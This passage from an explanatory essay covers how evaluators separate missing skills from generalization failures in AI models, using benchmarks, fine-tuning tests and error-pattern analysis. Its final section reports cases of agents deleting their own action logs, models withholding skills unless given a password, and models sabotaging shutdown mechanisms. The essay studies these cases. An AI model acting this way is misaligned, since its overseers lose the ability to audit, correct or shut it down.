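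The gap has since narrowed but remains. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard harness and 100% with the adapter, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% without the adapter and 97.5% with it.

Whether the missing 30 points are a test artefact depends on what the score is meant to measure. If it is meant to show whether GPT-6.2 Astra can learn an unfamiliar game, they are an artefact, because the model learned all the games when it could keep its work. ARC Prize wants the score to measure more than that, because it thinks a future general intelligence should be able to manage on the standard harness, where the model must choose what to write down. By that standard, the 30 points reflect a real weakness in taking notes.

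The adapter makes for a fairer comparison with people, at least on this point, because the human testers had no scratch pad but kept their memories between moves. It is also a closer guide to how the model will behave in use, since OpenAI applies the same two settings in ChatGPT and in its coding agent.

### When does help do part of the task?

After OpenAI published its result, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet rejected harnesses built specially for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He accepted general settings that all of a company's customers can use, provided that testers report the settings and the cost.

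The Decoder reports a test with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6, using a hand-made harness, scored 97.1% on a game the harness's designers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The designers had evidently done the learning for the first game, and their strategies didn't help with the second. Trying the same set-up on a task its designers have never seen is probably the best control for this kind of help.

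Chollet's line is harder to apply to a harness that supplies a general method but no facts about any particular game. Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe one in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. It has a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with this harness, compared with 13.33% with the official harness. Some of the gain came from reruns, because the team retried any game that scored below 80, allowing the model more reasoning, and kept the better result.

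The model still had to discover the rules of every game. But ARC Prize says it wants to test four abilities: exploring, modeling an unfamiliar environment, setting goals and planning. Because the harness includes instructions to model the environment and a method for doing so, GPT-5.6 Sol didn't have to make one of the main decisions itself. Its score is stronger evidence that it can follow a good method in a new setting than that it would have found the method on its own.

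GPT-6 Astra seems to have needed less direction. When ARC Prize ran it in a harness that let it run code, the model wrote its own tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then one for combat, and then one to predict the patrols. ARC Prize still attributes the result to the model and its tools together, partly because the human testers couldn't run code. Its policy is to test models without such tools unless it states otherwise.

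An evaluator can test more directly whether the skill comes from the harness by giving the same help to a model known to be weak at the task. Saved notes are of little use to a player who never works out any rules, so if the weak model also jumps to a high score, the harness is probably supplying the skill. Removing one piece of help at a time would then show which piece matters. Meyerson and colleagues' system would be a good candidate for this test because it combines a supplied rule, a fresh position and a vote.

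Mixing harnesses can also distort measures of progress. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in July and 99.95% for GPT-6 in September in the same column, although the first score comes from the standard harness and the second from the adapter. On the standard harness alone, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large gain for two months. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticizes OpenAI for announcing an era of artificial general intelligence based on the higher score. The headline goes too far, because a harness with no knowledge of the games could not have learned them for the model. But about 37 percentage points of the higher score did depend on letting the model keep its work.

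## What does a little training on the new cases reveal?

An evaluator can train the model briefly on examples of the new cases and then test it again. Unlike changing the harness or the wording of a question, this changes the model itself. If 100 examples fix a failure, the model probably didn't have to learn the whole skill from them. If thousands make no difference, it becomes more plausible that the model lacks the skill. The test is easy to run, but both conclusions can be wrong.

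### Inoculation by fine-tuning

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, compared the method to a vaccine, because the model gets a small dose of the data that defeats it. They wanted to know what follows when a model fails on a challenge dataset, a collection of cases designed to trip models up. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a model on the original dataset, then test it on new cases from the original dataset and on the challenge cases. The difference between the two scores is the gap.
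2. Continue training on a small number of challenge examples, and stop when the model no longer improves on a held-back set of original cases.
3. Test it again on both kinds of case, using challenge cases that it hasn't trained on.
4. Repeat with different numbers of examples, since the size of the dose may affect the result.

They distinguished three outcomes:

| Outcome | What it suggests |
|---|---|
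| The gap closes and the original score holds up | The original training data lacked variety |
| Neither score changes | This kind of model has a real weakness |
| The original score falls, whether or not the challenge score rises | The two datasets conflict, perhaps because one contains a cue that the other lacks |

In most of the tests, a model had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. One challenge dataset added "and true is true" to the end of the second sentence, and another added "and false is not true". These words don't affect the right answer, but they lowered the models' scores. A model called ESIM needed only 100 examples, less than 0.03% of its original training set, to close over 90% of the gap on each dataset, and it still did well on the original cases. This is good evidence of a generalization failure, because ESIM could already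 judge the sentences without the extra words and seems to have learned from the examples to ignore those words.

Spelling mistakes produced the second outcome. ESIM hardly improved, and neither did a version that also read words letter by letter. Liu and colleagues took this to mean that the model's weakness goes beyond recognizing individual words. But a model would also hardly improve after a few hundred examples if the skill took 10,000 to learn, so the second outcome can't show that a model is unable to learn a skill.

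The third outcome appeared on a dataset about numbers. ESIM closed the whole gap after training on 100 examples, but its score on the original cases fell substantially. It probably learned a shortcut that worked only on the challenge dataset, since 100 examples are unlikely to teach a model to reason about quantities. In 35% of the dataset's examples, the second sentence contained "more than" or "less than", and the right answer to 95% of those was "neither". Three rules of this kind are enough to score above 80%.

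### Gains that stop at the examples

A gain can be narrower than it looks even when the test contains no such obvious shortcut. In *Diversify Your Datasets*, Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019) tested BERT on number comparisons, such as whether "There are 3 apples on the table" implies that there are more than 2. BERT started at about 40% accuracy, with three possible answers. It did well after training on about 10,000 examples and was nearly perfect after 100,000. By the inoculation method, BERT failed at first because its original training data had not covered such comparisons, and it had no particular weakness.

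Rozen and colleagues then tuned the model only on numbers from 30 to 49 and tested it on other ranges, using the same sentence patterns. After 20,000 examples, its accuracy on numbers from 60 to 79 or from 200 to 299 was still below 70% and seemed to have stopped rising. It did much better on numbers from 30 to 49. The researchers suspect that it had mostly memorized which number in each pair was larger. That would have been feasible, because the range has only 400 ordered pairs, so 20,000 examples would show each pair about 50 times on average. They concluded that the model did have a weakness, the opposite of the inoculation verdict.

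Tuning on simple sentences about numbers did work almost as well for complex ones. On another skill, recognizing that "I baked him a cake" implies "I baked a cake for him", the gains carried over to new verbs but only partly from simple sentences to complex ones. Evaluators therefore have to test each kind of variation separately to learn how far a gain extends.

Gupta, Bhat and colleagues (2021), in *Is My Model Using the Right Evidence?*, studied a model that judged statements against a table of facts, such as the length and release date of an album. The model often ignored the relevant rows and relied on what it had learned before it saw the table. Tuning on altered examples didn't fix these habits, and it lowered the model's overall performance. This counts as the third outcome because the original score fell. Conflicting datasets could explain the result, but the model may also have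 lacked the skill of finding the right row and using it.

### How hard are the new cases in themselves?

A model may score low on new cases mainly because they are harder. In one of the WILDS datasets, models are trained to find wheat heads in photos of European fields and tested on photos of North American ones. Wheat heads are harder to pick out where the plants grow more densely. If the North American fields are denser, any model will do worse there, and comparing its scores on the two continents will exaggerate the effect of the distribution shift.

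Koh and colleagues recommend keeping the test cases the same and changing the training data. Ideally, they would train a second model entirely on the new kind of case, with as many examples as the first model had, but none of their datasets had enough. Where they could, they replaced part of the original training set with examples of the new kind and kept the total size similar.

On the wheat photos, this raised accuracy from 49.6% to 63.3%. The shift therefore accounts for about 14 points of the loss, and about 37 points remain even for a model that has trained on similar fields. This may slightly underestimate the shift's effect, because the second model had to learn both kinds of field at once.

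This control measures how difficult the cases are for a given kind of model and amount of data. It doesn't show what the first model could already do, because the second model had far more than a little training on the new fields.

### A model that may not know Spanish

In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)* (2023), Clymer, Baker and colleagues used brief tuning to measure what a model can already do. They studied reward models, which score how well an answer follows an instruction. Developers use them to train and monitor other models.

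Suppose a reward model has learned to judge answers in English and does badly in Spanish. It may have learned a rule that works only in English, or it may simply not know Spanish, because the language model it is built on had read very little of it. To allow for the second possibility, Clymer and colleagues divide one accuracy by another:

elicitation = S / T

S is the model's accuracy on the new cases after tuning on the familiar English examples. T, the target-tuned accuracy, is its accuracy on the new cases after brief tuning on them. If the model knows no Spanish, T should be low too, so the ratio won't indicate that the English training caused the failure.

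They limited the tuning for T to 650 examples to keep it distinct from ordinary training. They also compared seven tuning methods and used the best result for each kind of case.

In some of their tests, the right answer always appeared with certain wording in the prompt. A model tuned on those examples could reach a high T by learning the wording alone, so they measured T for these tests on a reference set with that wording removed. They saw no need for a separate set for most of the other tests.

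They created 69 distribution shifts and tested LLaMA models, which were current in 2023. Every question offered two answers. Some shifts were large changes of subject or format. Others were traps. For example, the better answer was always shorter in the training data but always longer in the test.

The largest model, with about 30 billion parameters, handled many of the large changes well. After tuning on Python programming problems, it reached 87% elicitation on questions about US history. It did much worse on the traps. For example, after tuning on ordinary instructions, it preferred blatantly disobedient answers when the prompt offered $100 for disobeying.

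T was close to 100% for most of the 69 shifts, while S averaged 66%. If T fairly measures what the model could do, missing skills explain few of these failures. Across the shifts, S was almost uncorrelated with T (below 0.07) but had a correlation of 0.7 with the accuracy of a crude policy that always picks the answer to which the language model assigns a higher probability. Clymer and colleagues suggest that the reward model may have learned to favour kinds of answer common in internet text, though they consider the evidence weak.

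Larger models did better on the large changes of subject and format, but on average they did no better on the traps. On six of the 15 hardest shifts, even the best tuning method scored close to chance or below it.

### Subtracting the guesses

The ratio S/T has a flaw in a two-choice test. A model that guesses every answer, before and after tuning, scores about 50% both times. Its elicitation is therefore 1, the best possible result, although it has shown no skill at all. An evaluator can correct for this by subtracting chance from both scores:

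corrected elicitation = (S − 50%) / (T − 50%)

Here are two invented models that both do badly on new cases:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| S | 55% | 65% |
| T | 60% | 95% |
| S/T | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Corrected elicitation | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Errors that tuning removes (T − S) | 5 points | 30 points |
| Errors that remain (100% − T) | 40 points | 5 points |

One way to understand the correction is to assume that a model answers some questions correctly without guessing and guesses on the rest. Under that assumption, Model A answered 10% of the questions without guessing before the extra tuning and 20% afterwards, so before tuning it was showing half of what it could do. For Model B, the share rose from 30% to 90%, so it was showing a third.

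Model A probably has a capability deficit, because it barely beats guessing even after training on the new cases. Its uncorrected ratio of 0.92 misleadingly looks like almost perfect generalization. Model B more likely has a generalization failure, since brief training on the new cases removes most of its errors.

The corrected ratio isn't enough for a diagnosis either. It is higher for Model A than for Model B, but only because Model A has so little skill. It is also unstable when T is near 50%. With 250 test questions, each of Model A's scores has a standard error of about 3 points, which is large compared with the 5 and 10 points in the corrected fraction. S and T are more informative separately than as a ratio.

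The correction makes a large difference to some of Clymer and colleagues' own results:

| Tuned on | Tested on | S | T | S/T | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern puzzles | Not pandering to the user | 94.4% | 96.8% | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Python problems | Not repeating common misconceptions | 58.8% | 93.9% | 0.63 | 0.20 |
| Maths problems | Obeying despite a reward for disobeying | 45.6% | 91.9% | 0.50 | −0.11 |
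| Pattern puzzles | Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer | 13.2% | 100% | 0.13 | −0.74 |

A model that couldn't tell the answers apart would score about 50%, so a score of 13.2% means that this model consistently picked the tempting answer. The negative value shows this, whereas an S/T of 0.13 looks like a small amount of skill.

### Did the tuning teach the skill?

All of this assumes that T measures what the model could do before the extra tuning. If the tuning teaches the skill, T is too high, and a capability deficit will look like a generalization failure. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that this may have happened in some of their tests. In one, the model reads clues such as "F is denser than G" about seven materials and has to find, for example, the second densest. A LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters reached 99% on the hard version after tuning. Clymer and colleagues found this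 suspiciously good and think the tuning may have built a new circuit for the puzzle, which needs only a simple procedure.

The usual reply is that a few hundred examples are too few to teach much. This is convincing when there are very few examples. Clymer and colleagues found that including just six examples of the new cases among the 650 used for tuning completely changed how the model generalized, for most of the shifts where they tried it. Six examples can hardly teach a model to judge answers, but they could show it which of two familiar rules to follow. With hundreds of examples, how convincing the reply is depends on how simple the skill is, since ESIM apparently needed only 100 to pick up its shortcut.

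An evaluator could also make the opposite mistake and take a wrong generalization for a missing skill. In the test where the better answers switched from short to long, the model kept preferring short ones even when 10% of the tuning examples contradicted that rule. It had learned the training data almost perfectly, so it may have memorized the exceptions and kept the rule for everything else. This could easily look like an inability to judge long answers. Tuning only on the new cases, as Clymer and colleagues did to measure T, avoids the problem because the old rule fails on every example.

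Another reply is to compare how quickly the model learns with how quickly an untrained model learns, as in the definition of capability by quick tuning. An evaluator could train a network with random parameters on the same 650 density puzzles. If it also reached 99%, the examples alone would be enough to teach the puzzle, and T would show nothing about what the LLaMA model had learned before. If it stayed at chance, the LLaMA model must have already had some useful ability, which might be the skill itself or only the ability to read the clues.

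A third check is whether the gain extends to cases the tuning didn't cover. When BERT was tuned on numbers from 30 to 49, the gain mostly stayed within that range, so the tuning seems to have taught something narrow. If the tuning had also fixed BERT's comparisons of numbers from 200 to 299, memorized pairs couldn't explain the gain, and BERT would probably have had the skill all along.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose measuring how much a model absorbs from the tuning examples. They point out that a hidden skill and an absent one can produce the same score before tuning, and that tuning can raise the score in both cases. Their measure adds up how much worse the model predicts each example, just before training on it, than the finished model predicts new cases:

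excess description length = Σ (loss on example i before training on it − average loss of the finished model on new cases)

The loss is −log₂ of the probability that the model gives to the right answer, so the total is in bits. A model that gives each of two answers a 50% chance has a loss of 1 bit per example. If it stays at 50% for the first 10 examples and then gives every right answer a probability close to 100%, the total is about 10 bits. If it stays at 50% for the first 400 examples instead, the total is about 400 bits. T is almost the same in both cases, but the second model got far more information from the tuning, so the tuning is more likely to have taught it the skill.

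A low total isn't enough to tell whether the model lacked the skill or generalized wrongly, though. Donoway and colleagues show that a single example can remove many bits of uncertainty about which rule applies. Early examples may also mostly teach the answer format, which adds to the total without adding any skill.

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, suggest asking whether the original model could already produce the right behaviour within a realistic number of attempts. If it could, training that only makes the behaviour more frequent is elicitation. They show that even a very large gain can be of this kind. In reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the original model, the ideal result gives each answer y a probability proportional to

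p₀(y) × exp(R(y) / β)

where p₀ is the original model's probability for that answer, R is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Say the original model gives the right answer 1% of the time and a wrong one 99% of the time, with rewards of 1 and 0. At β = 0.2, the right answer rises to 60%, and at β = 0.1 it rises to 99.6%. The model has gone from almost always wrong to almost always right without producing any answer that it couldn't produce before.

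A low T can also mislead, because a model might withhold a skill it has, as some experimental models do unless the prompt contains a password.

### Models with a known fault

Researchers can check a diagnosis only if they know why the model failed, and with ordinary models the cause is usually uncertain. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built models that fail for a known reason. They put either "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B" in front of easy multiple-choice science questions and trained a small model, Gemma 3 1B, to imitate two characters. "Alice" answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, while "Bob" does the reverse. The model learned to play each character about half the time.

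Next, they gave it reinforcement learning on questions with label A only. The model then played Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% under label A and fell from 40% to zero under label B. Training under label B instead had the opposite effect. The questions were the same under both labels, so the drop to zero came from the change in character, not from harder questions or missing knowledge.

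Three other models, including one with 27 billion parameters, showed the same pattern. It also appeared in a model when two different sets of questions replaced the two labels. In another version, the characters had no names and differed in whether they reasoned in English or Chinese. Reinforcement learning under label B made the model reason in Chinese nearly all the time, and its accuracy under label A fell from 55% to 11%.

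Such models could expose errors in a diagnostic method. An evaluator who doesn't know how the model was built would apply the method, and the researchers would compare the verdict with the known cause. Inoculation might give the wrong verdict, because tuning the finished Alice model on correct answers under label B could bring Bob back and ruin its score under label A. That is the third outcome, which suggests conflicting datasets, although the questions are identical. Reinforcement learning could fail if the model always refuses under label B, because it would never earn a reward there and the skill would seem absent.

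Checking whether gains extend to cases left out of the training could also mislead an evaluator. In another of Barzdukas and colleagues' experiments, the labels were years, and each character answered questions up to a certain year and refused later ones. Training on 2025 questions and then on 2026 questions raised accuracy for each year in turn, but accuracy for 2027 stayed at zero. An evaluator might conclude that each round had taught something narrow, as with BERT's number pairs, even though the model could answer the questions all along.

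A fair trial would also need matching models that lack the skill. Otherwise, a method that called every failure a generalization failure would get a perfect score. A method that works on these models also might not work on ordinary ones, whose faults nobody introduced deliberately and whose inputs rarely carry such clear labels. Barzdukas and colleagues relaxed several of their simplifications one at a time but found it difficult to relax them all at once.

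## What can the pattern of errors show?

Evaluators can't always fine-tune a model, and with closed models they often see only the answers, but wrong answers can be informative too. A model that adds only the last two digits of each number answers 134 to 478 + 256 every time, while one whose addition breaks down on longer numbers might answer 724 in one run and 834 in the next. This suggests that consistent errors point to a wrong rule and scattered errors point to a missing or broken skill.

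A model's errors can be consistent in two ways. The model may give the same wrong answer whenever it gets the same question, or its wrong answers to different questions may all follow one rule. Finding such a rule requires testing the model on different questions, not just repeating one.

### Bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured what happens when a model gets the same question many times. They wanted to know whether capable AI systems will fail by steadily pursuing a wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal at all. They split a model's error into two parts:

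error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how much the individual answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = variance / error

In an invented question with four options, A is correct, and one model answers A in 10 of 100 runs and B in the other 90. If we write each answer as four numbers, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the rest, the model's average answer is (0.1, 0.9, 0, 0). The bias² term is the squared distance between this average and the right answer, (1, 0, 0, 0), which is 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62. Each wrong run is at a squared distance of 2 from the right answer, so the total error is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and the variance is the remaining 0.18.

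| Model | A (right) | B | C | D | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats one wrong answer | 10 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 1.62 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Spreads its errors evenly | 10 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 1.08 | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| Guesses | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Usually right, with one repeated wrong answer | 90 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.90 |

The top two models are equally accurate, and the measure separates them as intended. The bottom row is more awkward. That model's only wrong answer is B, just like the model in the top row, yet its error-incoherence is 0.90 because it is usually right. The measure therefore depends on how often a model errs as well as on how its errors are spread. (These figures use the Brier score, one of several versions that Hägele and colleagues tried. Their main results use a version based on logarithms, which gives different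 numbers but puts the top two models in the same order.)

The researchers tested models that were current in summer 2025: Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. They usually ran each question at least 30 times. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, questions about the model's own attitudes to things like being shut down, and SWE-bench, in which agents repair real software. For SWE-bench, they recorded which of the software's tests passed after each run and measured how much that pattern varied between runs.

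Errors were more incoherent on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions, which were also the harder questions. The quirk in the bottom row of the table can't explain this. Models are right less often on hard questions, and that would lower the incoherence measure on any one question if the spread of wrong answers stayed the same.

To separate length from difficulty, Hägele and colleagues split the runs on each question at the median reasoning length. Accuracy was about the same in both groups, but the longer runs were more incoherent. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that the questions may be the cause, since a long argument can perhaps make more of the options look plausible than a short one, whichever model is answering.

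Among the Qwen3 models, which had up to 32 billion parameters, the larger ones' errors were less incoherent on easy general-knowledge questions and somewhat more incoherent on the hardest, though this second trend was noisy. The quirk does matter here, because if a larger model goes from always failing a hard question to sometimes getting it right, its error-incoherence rises even if its wrong answer never changes. In a summary of the work, the team calls the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence inconsistent and the effect of longer tasks its most robust finding.

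### Steady errors from a missing skill

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the blogger RobertM objected that bias from a lack of ability differs from bias from a tendency to pursue something else. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question would count as perfectly coherent under the paper's measure. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, agreed about the broken model but defended the measure as a way to study what kind of errors remain as models improve, rather than how many.

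Real models also fall back on defaults. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analyzed 265,000 answers collected in a graduate course by asking models each question 50 times. On about three quarters of the difficult science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of runs, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong.

Ding then shuffled the options for 48 of the questions. GPT-4.1 chose the same answer regardless of its position on only 56% of them, and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini did so on 35%. Both models chose option D only about 15% of the time, whatever it contained. Part of their consistency therefore came from the position of the options. If the invented model's 90 Bs came from habitually choosing the second option, shuffling would lead it to choose different answers, some of them correct by chance.

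A consistent error can also come from a mistake in the answer key. GPT-4.1 and three Claude models all got the same six of 46 questions wrong, and on one of them all four chose D where the key had B. Ding thinks a minority of the questions are ambiguous or mislabelled, and failures on those would be artefacts of the test.

*VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (Hong, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest case of a weak skill with repeatable errors. The researchers showed six models that handle images a spiral with eight coloured dots on it and asked for the colours in order along the line. People were right about 99% of the time, even when the turns of the spiral were close together. On those tight spirals, the best model got 48% right and two models scored zero. When a model failed on the same image in two runs, it gave the same wrong sequence in 42 to 74% of cases, depending on the model.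 Eight colours can appear in 40,320 orders, so chance can hardly explain this.

Even the claim that errors are consistent needs checking. *MortarBench* (2026), which tests agents that process mortgage applications, has two versions of the documents for each question. When a model got one version wrong, it was more likely to get the other wrong, by a factor of 10.7 for Gemini, 6.8 for GPT-5.5 and 3.0 for Mistral. The paper concludes that most of the errors come from false beliefs rather than random variation.

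But a model with no false beliefs can produce ratios like these if it guesses on the harder questions. Suppose a model errs 2% of the time on nine tenths of the questions and guesses among four options on the rest. If it gets one version of a question wrong, it has a 61% chance of getting the other wrong, because the question is probably one of the hard ones. If it gets the first version right, that chance is 4%, so the ratio is about 15. Checking whether the two wrong answers reflect the same mistake would be more telling.

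### A steady goal behind erratic behaviour

The inference can also fail in the other direction. An agent may always head for the same wrong place but make mistakes on the way, and so end up somewhere different each time.

Hägele and colleagues found something similar with a correct target when they trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. As the networks got larger, bias fell faster than variance. The researchers take this to mean that the networks learned where to go sooner than they learned to move towards it reliably over many steps. Networks trained to approach the wrong point could have failed just as erratically. The agents-and-devices comparison that Langosco and colleagues used has the same weakness, since clumsy movement makes a purposeful path harder to recognize.

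An agent can also lose track of its goal partway through a task. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* proposes that many incoherent failures happen because an instruction from early in a long task no longer influences the model by the time it matters. The post suggests repeating the instruction just before the decision. If the behaviour then improves, the model's values were probably fine and it had lost track of the context. The post offers no data for this conjecture, but it is easy to test.

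Variation can even be part of a good strategy. One reply to RobertM's post points out that the best play in many games is to choose moves at random with the right frequencies. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who always makes the same move is easy to beat.

### Predicting the wrong answer

An evaluator needs more than a count of repeated answers. A much stronger test is to state a specific wrong rule in advance and check whether it predicts the model's wrong answers on new questions. The rule has to come first because someone who has already seen 20 wrong answers can nearly always find some rule that fits them.

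The candidate rules also have to predict different answers to the new questions, as they do for three-digit sums with carries. A random slip would rarely give the answer that "add the last two digits" predicts, so a handful of matches would be convincing. Base-9 addition allows equally specific predictions, because a model that ignores the instruction should give the base-10 answer. Multiple-choice tests need more questions, because with four options a random wrong answer matches the prediction a third of the time. About 7 matches in 20 errors would be expected by chance.

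Hong and colleagues did something close to this. In an earlier task with several separate wires, they had noticed that models often started on the right wire and then jumped to a neighbouring one. They designed the spirals to provoke the same mistake, expecting models to jump to the next turn more often as the turns got closer. The table shows the results for three of the models, per 100 images:

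| Model | Correct, wide spacing | Correct, tight spacing | Jumps, wide spacing | Jumps, tight spacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 94.7 | 20.3 | 2.7 | 53.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.0 | 0 | 13.0 | 61.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.0 | 48.3 | 0 | 3.3 |

The prediction worked well for GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.5 but not for Gemini 3 Flash, which rarely jumped and mostly made other kinds of errors. Without the prediction, all three would just have looked bad at tight spirals.

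Correctly predicting a model's errors shows that they have a common source, but that source may still be a missing skill. For example, the errors of a model that drops every carry are predictable because the model lacks the skill of carrying. The evaluator therefore also has to check familiar cases, where that model fails too.

By the same reasoning, Sonnet 4.5 probably has a capability deficit, because it got most of the widely spaced spirals wrong too. GPT-5.4 handled those well, so it seems more likely to have a skill that breaks down under harder conditions, even though both models made the same characteristic mistake.

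### Do shortcuts show up in OOD scores?

Evaluators often skip this work and treat a good score on an OOD test as evidence that a model has learned the right rule. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) checked that assumption in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, using models trained on the SQuAD dataset to answer questions by picking out a phrase from a passage.

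The researchers ranked the models by their scores on five other datasets, and again by how little the models relied on five known shortcuts, such as choosing a phrase close to words from the question. To measure reliance on a shortcut, they divided SQuAD's own test questions into those the shortcut can solve and those it can't, then calculated how far accuracy dropped from the first group to the second. This method tests a rule named in advance, but it predicts only where a model will fail, not what it will answer.

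They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other:

| Dataset used to rank the models | Agreement with the shortcut ranking (τ) |
|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 |
| NewsQA | 0.75 |
| SQuAD (familiar questions) | 0.70 |
| SearchQA | 0.25 |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 |

If there are no ties, a τ of 0.81 means that the two rankings put about 90% of pairs of models in the same order. At 0.09 the figure is about 55%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Two of the five OOD tests were therefore much worse at revealing shortcuts than an ordinary test on familiar questions.

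One likely reason is that the datasets share shortcuts. When Štefánik and colleagues trained a model on TriviaQA or SearchQA instead, it relied on the same shortcuts about five times as heavily as the SQuAD model did. A model that has learned a wrong rule can therefore score well on a new dataset where the rule still works. But shared shortcuts can't be the whole explanation, since TriviaQA was also the best dataset for exposing shortcuts. The study covers only shortcuts that earlier researchers had already identified, so a model that seems free of them may rely on others.

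### Removing the effect of familiar skill

A model that is better at the task in general will tend to do better on all OOD tests, which limits what using several of them can show. If two scores rise together, that may show only that the model is getting better at the task, not how its skill carries over.

Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2026), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, removed this common cause. They trained three families of language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using up to 128 examples from one dataset. At many points during training they tested each model on the familiar dataset and on seven others. They then worked out what score on each OOD test would be expected from the familiar score, and kept the difference:

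residual = actual OOD score − OOD score predicted from the familiar score

Suppose models that score 80% on familiar cases usually score 60% on some OOD test. If one of them scores 65% on that test, its residual is +5 points. The partial correlation between two OOD tests is the correlation between their residuals. It measures whether models that beat the score predicted from familiar cases on one test tend to do so on the other.

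The correlations between tests followed no general pattern. For SNLI and PAWS, the partial correlation was 0.78 in SmolLM, a model with 3 billion parameters, and −0.88 in the largest OLMo 2 model, although both had trained on the same dataset. What helped SmolLM on one test tended to help it on the other, while the OLMo model tended to gain on one as it lost on the other. A single out-of-distribution score is therefore a poor guide to how a model will do under a different shift.

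The correction helps with the diagnosis because a missing capability should lower the familiar score too. After an evaluator removes the part of an OOD score that the familiar score predicts, the remainder is more likely to reflect how well the skill generalizes. A shortcut that helps on one test and misleads the model on the other should also produce a negative partial correlation.

But correcting for the score on the familiar test also removes some of the evidence for any shortcut that raises that score. The correction also can't account for a skill that the familiar test never required. Boglioni and colleagues add that their results cover only one kind of task and depend partly on how well they could predict each OOD score.

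After training on SNLI, the largest OPT model scored 86.0% on a dataset called MNLI but 49.7% on PAWS, where guessing would score 50%. PAWS asks whether two sentences mean the same thing when they use nearly the same words in a different order. If the model can't use word order, it might guess and get about half of the "yes" pairs and half of the "no" pairs wrong. If it follows the rule that sentences with the same words mean the same thing, it should get nearly every "no" pair wrong and hardly any "yes" pairs. Counting the errors of each kind could separate these two explanations, which the overall score can't do. A habit of answering "yes" to everything would produce the same errors on PAWS as the same-words rule, but it would also continue on pairs that share few words.

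## When an AI agent misbehaves, was it a mistake or a wrong goal?

Counting errors requires many answers to similar questions, but an investigation of a misbehaving agent may start with a single record of what it did. Suppose a user asks an agent to free up disk space, and the agent deletes the logs of its own actions. It may or may not have recognized what the logs were.

### What counts as a mistake

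*If we had a misalignment warning shot* separates mistakes, in which a system causes harm without realizing it, from misalignment, in which it knows it is violating the user's intent and goes ahead anyway. This distinction overlaps with the one between missing skills and wrong generalization, but they don't coincide:

| Explanation | Why the agent deleted the logs | Mistake or misalignment? |
|---|---|---|
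| Capability deficit | It can't tell logs from temporary files on any system | Mistake |
| Capability misgeneralization | It recognizes logs on familiar systems but not on this one | Mistake |
| Goal misgeneralization | It learned to free as much space as possible | Misalignment if it knew the user would object, otherwise a mistake |
| Test artefact | The instructions told it to delete every large file, and the logs were large | Neither, since it did what the user asked |

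A wrong goal is therefore not enough for misalignment in this sense. The CoinRun agent ran past the coin, but nothing suggests that it knew what its developers wanted. An agent can also be misaligned without having a wrong goal, if it knowingly breaks one of the user's rules to finish the task it was given.

The answer depends on what the agent believed, which its actions don't show directly. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) divides an agent's decision into a belief about the situation, preferences over outcomes, and a mechanism that turns the two into an action. Any of the three can fail on its own. An agent might know what the logs are, prefer to keep them, and still issue the wrong command.

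Saying that a language model "knows" something is also a little imprecise. The post on warning shots concedes that a model may be "split-brained", with one part of the network driving an action while another represents a negative judgement of it. Its working definition of a motive is any simple factor that helps explain the model's behaviour across many situations.

Many papers use the term "misalignment" without establishing what the agent knew. In *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026), an agent asked to request $30 tries to send money instead, and the paper counts this as misalignment. By the definition above, it is almost certainly a mistake, so what one paper reports as a high rate of "misalignment" may be what another would report as a high rate of mistakes.

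### Does a model that resists shutdown want to survive?

The best-studied case began when Palisade Research reported that some models sabotage a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. This looked like self-preservation. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* tested that interpretation in a similar set-up, mainly with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

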